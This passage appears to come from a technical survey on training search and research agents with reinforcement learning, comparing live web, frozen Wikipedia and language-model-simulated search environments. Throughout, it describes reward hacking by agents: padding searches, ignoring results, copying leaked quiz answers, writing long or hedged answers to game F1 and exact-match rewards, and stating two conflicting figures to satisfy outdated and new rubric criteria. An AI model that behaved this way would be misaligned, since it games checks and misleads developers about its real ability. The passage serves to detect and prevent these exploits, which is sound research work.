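The simplest fix for citations is to save the text that the agent received and score against that. DR Tulu's citation reward does this with snippets, and the CaRR reward does it with retrieved pages, so an accurate citation isn't penalized if the page later changes. *VistaHop* also records the search provider, the query, the time, and the rank, address, title and snippet of each result. With such a log, a developer can see whether two rollouts differed because the agent searched better in one or because Google returned better results.

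Checking a citation against a saved copy of the page doesn't show whether the source is current, so an agent can cite a ten-year-old page for the price of solar panels and still earn full marks. The live check in *EverydayBench* can detect facts that have changed on the cited page, but it also penalises the agent for changes the agent could not have foreseen. Developers could use saved pages for the training reward and live pages to test how long a report remains useful.

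Rubrics, like reference answers, can go out of date. DR Tulu's initial criteria, written after a search before training, apply for all 70 days of the run, alongside any later criteria. If a manufacturer announced a solar panel with record-breaking efficiency halfway through, an original criterion could still reward reporting the old record while a newer one rewarded reporting the new record. A report could satisfy both by presenting each figure as the current record in a different paragraph.

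To prevent this, a developer could repeat the original search at intervals and delete any criterion that the new results contradict. The rollouts' own searches can only partly replace this, because if all eight rely on old pages, the criteria written from them will probably be out of date too. The rubric writer also needs access to the search results. When Shao and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B to write rubrics, they gave it only the final answers because the full rollouts were too long, so it had no retrieved text that could show a figure was old.

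## Live, frozen and simulated search as training environments

A developer can keep changes to the web from affecting training by replacing live search. The two main substitutes are a frozen collection of documents and a language model that imitates a search engine. For example, an agent asked what year a small museum burned down might search either one for the museum's name and the word "fire".

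| Environment | What the search returns | What a developer can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Live web | Whatever ranks highly that day, perhaps a newspaper archive and the quiz page | Only what the software saved |
| Frozen collection | Passages from, say, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | Every passage and its rank, by repeating the query |
| Simulated engine | Short passages that a language model writes on the spot | The saved text, but no real sources behind it |

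Choosing between live, frozen and simulated search does not change the reward. In any of them, an agent can pad its work with needless searches, ignore what they return (tool-call hacking) or write to suit a lenient judge. Xu and colleagues, for instance, saw reasoning markers multiply when the agent searched a frozen copy of Wikipedia. The environments differ mainly in whether the agent can find a leaked answer and whether the evidence agrees with the reference.

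### The live web

Training with live search takes a lot of engineering. Each training step in *DeepResearcher* uses 256 questions with 16 rollouts per question, so thousands of searches and page requests can go out at once. *DeepResearcher* handled them with a cluster of 50 servers and had to stay within the search provider's rate limits. Some websites detected the automated visits and returned irrelevant content or nothing, so the software had to retry.

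Training on the live web removes none of the exploits. Blocklists like the one Pang and colleagues use keep out only the copies of an answer that have been listed. However, the agent practises with the same tools and messy web content it will encounter in use, so there is no artificial environment whose quirks it could exploit. Saved logs record what evidence the agent had in a rollout, but rerunning the rollout with one thing changed is harder because the search engine may return different pages.

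### A frozen collection

Search-R1, an early open agent, trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018. As long as the search software stays the same, a query returns the same passages whatever day the agent runs it, and no page can change after the agent cites it. Wikipedia also leaves out quiz sites and dataset mirrors, so the agent has few posted answers to copy. A broader saved collection would keep any leaked answers present when it was saved, but the developer would have to remove them only once.

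Repeatable search also makes some exploits easier to detect. For example, a developer can run the missing-evidence test from *LiveBrowseComp*, which removes the supporting pages. But repeating an experiment exactly requires knowing more than the date of the copy. *SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) lists the other choices that affect an agent's score, including how the software splits articles into passages, ranks them and formats them for the agent, and specifies all of these choices for its own environment.

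Freezing the documents causes another problem if they disagree with the reference answers. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *SearchGym* that such disagreements penalise sound reasoning, reward invented answers that happen to match, and make training unstable. Suppose a question from 2020 asks where a film director who died in 2019 had died, but the 2018 copy of Wikipedia describes the director as alive. An agent can earn the reward by answering from memory but not by relying on its searches. Answering from memory is likely to work in this environment anyway, because language models have usually seen much of Wikipedia in their original training.

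*DeepResearcher* also objects, on different grounds, that training on a fixed collection relies on the assumption that the collection already contains the necessary information. An agent that always finds its answer there gets no practice in recognising that a source is missing or outdated.

Report-writing agents can also train on frozen documents. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) uses about 2.71 million abstracts of scientific papers and 150,000 web pages that Gemini 2.0 Flash condensed into summaries. If a summary contains a claim that the original page doesn't support, an agent that repeats the claim and cites the summary would still satisfy a judge that reads the same summary.

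### A language model as the search engine

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents without a search engine, using a language model to simulate the results. They first had one model answer questions with a real search engine and collected its queries and the results. A judge labelled a result useful if it contained enough information to answer the query, and noisy if it didn't. They then trained a second model on these examples to write useful or noisy results, depending on which word appeared in its prompt. During the agent's training, this second model answered every query with five documents of about 30 words each.

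The documents get worse as training goes on. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy documents is

$$p_i = p_{\text{start}} + \frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_{\text{end}}-p_{\text{start}})$$

For a seven-billion-parameter policy, the probability rises from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through it is only 0.25, so most of the difficulty comes late.

A simulated engine has no leaked pages, outages or rate limits. But Sun and colleagues put the training question and the reference answer in the engine's prompt to make up for gaps in its knowledge. In their printed examples, only the useful documents contain the correct answer, not the noisy ones. An agent might therefore get the year of the museum fire from a query too vague to find it on Google.

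The agent might also learn to search repeatedly instead of searching well. Suppose the software decides separately for each query whether the documents will be noisy. At the end of the seven-billion-parameter run, one search would return useful documents 25% of the time, and three searches would return them at least once 58% of the time, even if the queries never improved. This exploit is hypothetical. In a run with a small Llama model, the number of turns fell at first and then rose along with the reward, which Sun and colleagues attribute to better retrieval, but an agent that only searched more often could produce the same curve. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by sending the engine deliberately poor queries and counting how often it still returns the answer.

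The engine also produces fabricated evidence. For a query about second place in the 2018 Tour de France, one of the useful documents correctly names Tom Dumoulin but puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, in third. The reward depends only on Dumoulin, so the false detail does not lower it. The printed documents also have no web addresses, so the agent cannot open a page or practise judging a source.

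An outdated reference answer also becomes harder to notice. If the stored answer to the population question is "China", the useful documents will probably name China too. The agent then has no reason to prefer old pages, but the developer is no longer warned by rollouts that cite recent pages contradicting the reference.

Sun and colleagues observed one hack in preliminary experiments with an exact-match reward. The policy often wrote very long answers to raise the chance of including the correct one. A strict exact match would give such answers no reward, so their check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. They switched to an F1 reward to discourage long answers. The exploit came from the reward and would probably have worked with Google search too.

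### Invented worlds

Zhang and colleagues' own environment avoids both the mismatched references and the answer in the prompt. They invented people, organisations and the relations between them, then had a language model write an encyclopaedia-style page for each of about 3,600 entities. The questions follow links from one page to another. The software tests each link with 15 queries and keeps it only if at least five retrieve the right page, which makes it very likely that a search can find each step of the answer.

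Because the facts are invented, the model can't have memorized them, no outside website has the answers, and the reference answers never go out of date. The reward is still F1, which lets an agent hedge by giving two names. The pages also agree with the stored facts by design, so trusting the first relevant page almost always works, and the agent has no reason to check a travel blog against a newspaper archive.

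*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines invented facts with a simulated search engine. Each of its 1,000 search environments has a database of 300 to 500 rows, and a database query computes the correct answer. A language model then generates the search results and pages. One environment contains a ranking of smartphones for 2029, with real brands and model numbers that don't exist. The paper reports that skills learned in these environments transferred to real searches on the WideSearch benchmark. Developers can also check the generated pages against the fixed database, while ZeroSearch has no such reference.

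Using real brands carries a small risk that the model will learn to repeat invented claims about them in other contexts. The training code normally leaves tool output out of the loss, but the agent's own reasoning repeats those claims and is included.

### Agents trained live and offline

Wan and colleagues compared eight seven-billion-parameter agents on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. Besides the agents already described, they tested R1-Searcher, which they class as trained offline, and ASearcher and WebSailor, which they class as trained live.

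| Agent | Training environment | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Static or simulated | 18.8 |
| R1-Searcher | Static or simulated | 40.8 |
| Search-R1 | Static or simulated | 50.9 |
| DeepResearcher | Live | 56.6 |
| ASearcher | Live | 57.6 |
| Wan and colleagues' base agent | Live | 61.4 |
| WebSailor | Live | 66.8 |
| Wan and colleagues' best agent | Live | 71.1 |

Every live-trained agent beat every offline-trained one, but the agents differ in much more than their environment, so the table can't establish Wan and colleagues' conclusion that live search during training substantially improves performance. ASearcher was trained asynchronously, so some updates used rollouts from an older version of the policy. DeepResearcher trained for 34 steps and Wan and colleagues' base agent for 320. WebSailor was trained on carefully constructed synthetic questions.

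Such choices made a large difference between Wan and colleagues' own two agents. Both trained on the live web, but the better one used a different algorithm, better questions and a judge's reward instead of F1, and it tolerated more errors during the test. Together, these changes added 9.7 points, more than the 5.8-point gap between Search-R1 and DeepResearcher, the closest pair across the two groups.

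ZeroSearch's result also looks wrong. It scored 13.8% on HotpotQA in this comparison, but 32.0% to 34.6% in Sun and colleagues' own tests, which used the stricter exact match. Zhang and colleagues measured about 39% with a judge. A model trained to write tool calls in one format can fail in software that expects another, and this seems a more likely explanation for the low score than a failure of simulated training.

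*DeepResearcher* makes the stronger claim that training on the real web is a fundamental requirement for robust research skills. Its main evidence is Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that often need sources outside Wikipedia. DeepResearcher got 72.8% right, compared with 65.6% for R1-Searcher. R1-Searcher could also use web search in the test, but according to the paper it restricted every query to Wikipedia, so some of the gap may come from the pages it could reach.

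Results on long reports don't favour live training either. When Shao and colleagues tested agents on four report benchmarks, Search-R1 averaged 14.9 and the live-trained version of ASearcher averaged 10.3. Both agents had trained on short questions, which probably explains their low scores better than the training environment does.

### Closer comparisons

Sun and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment. They trained the same three-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same questions with the same F1 reward, changing only the search engine, then tested every agent with Google.

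| Search engine during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Google | 32.8 |
| Simulated, 3 billion parameters | 30.5 |
| Simulated, 7 billion parameters | 33.5 |
| Simulated, 14 billion parameters | 34.5 |
| Simulated, 14 billion parameters, constant noise | 32.6 |

The largest simulated engine did slightly better than Google, but only with the schedule that made the documents worse over time. With a constant 50% chance of noisy documents, the lead disappeared. That test doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because the scheduled run for this model ended at 25% noise and averaged only about 10%. The agent may have benefited from easier searches overall rather than from their order.

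Differences of one or two points could be chance, and the tables give no error ranges, but the largest simulated engine beat Google with all six policy models that Sun and colleagues tried, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Agents that had come to depend heavily on an engine that supplies the answer should have done much worse when they switched to Google, but these agents did not, at least on short factual questions.

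ASearcher allows another comparison because it has one version trained on local documents and another trained on the web. Zhang and colleagues tested both on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where the local version averaged 56.6% and the web version 54.6%. The whole difference came from questions that require several facts. This result suggests that the large advantage of live training in Wan and colleagues' table depends on other differences between the agents. It doesn't prove that local training is better, because the test used the kind of environment in which the local version had trained.

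These comparisons all measure accuracy, not how often the agents copied answers, padded their searches or ignored evidence, so they don't show which environment produces the least reward hacking. To find out, a developer could train the same initial policy separately in each of the three environments, with the same questions and reward, then run the missing-evidence test on each resulting agent.

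### What the searches cost

Both papers on simulated environments cite high search fees as a reason to avoid the live web, but they assume very different prices. Sun and colleagues estimate $586.70 for 64,000 Google queries, or about $9.20 per thousand. Zhang and colleagues put 720,000 queries at a little over $500, or about $0.70 per thousand.

Renting processors for the same 64,000 queries costs $70.80 with the largest simulated engine and $35.40 with the middle one. At the higher search price, both are much cheaper than Google. At the lower price, Google would cost about $45, less than the largest simulated engine.

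Longer runs cost more. DR Tulu's million rollouts made three or four tool calls each. If every call had been a paid search, the fees would have been about $2,000 to $37,000 at these two rates. The actual cost was probably well below $37,000, because the paper search was free and results for repeated queries came from a cache.

### Combining the environments

A cache freezes a small part of the live web, which can make copying more reliable. An agent that pastes in the whole question sends the same query every time. If the first search found the quiz page, the cache will return that page to every later rollout with the same query until the entry expires. But the developer can search the cache for copies of the training questions and delete them.

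A developer can also save all the pages from a live run and use them as a frozen collection for the next run. The new policy will send queries that the old one never sent, so the software needs its own way of ranking the saved pages, and some pages the new policy needs will be missing. The collection also reflects what the old policy searched for, so if that policy had learned to look for quiz pages, the collection will contain a lot of them.

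Alibaba's team does not rely on the live web throughout training because web data changes and every call costs money, according to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The team generates early training data mostly without live search. It then tests its reinforcement-learning methods in a local simulation, where it can repeat an experiment and trace a change to its cause, and uses the real web for the final training. The report acknowledges that the simulation covers less than the web and differs from it.

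Starting in simulation lets a developer find and fix a reward that encourages padding before paying for live searches. But the simulation can't reveal exploits that depend on the web, such as finding an unlisted mirror of the questions. Developers therefore have to keep checking during the live stage, where DR Tulu's citations got worse after thousands of steps without the citation reward.

Small differences between training and test tools may matter little. DR Tulu was trained with Crawl4AI, a page reader the team hosted itself to save money, but its main evaluation used a commercial reader from Jina. When Shao and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Crawl4AI, the average score was 66.0 instead of 65.5, and no benchmark score changed by a full point. Developers can apparently train with a cheaper page reader without losing much. The result is weaker evidence about frozen or simulated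 search, because both readers opened live pages and about 90% of the agent's calls on the scientific benchmark were to paper search.
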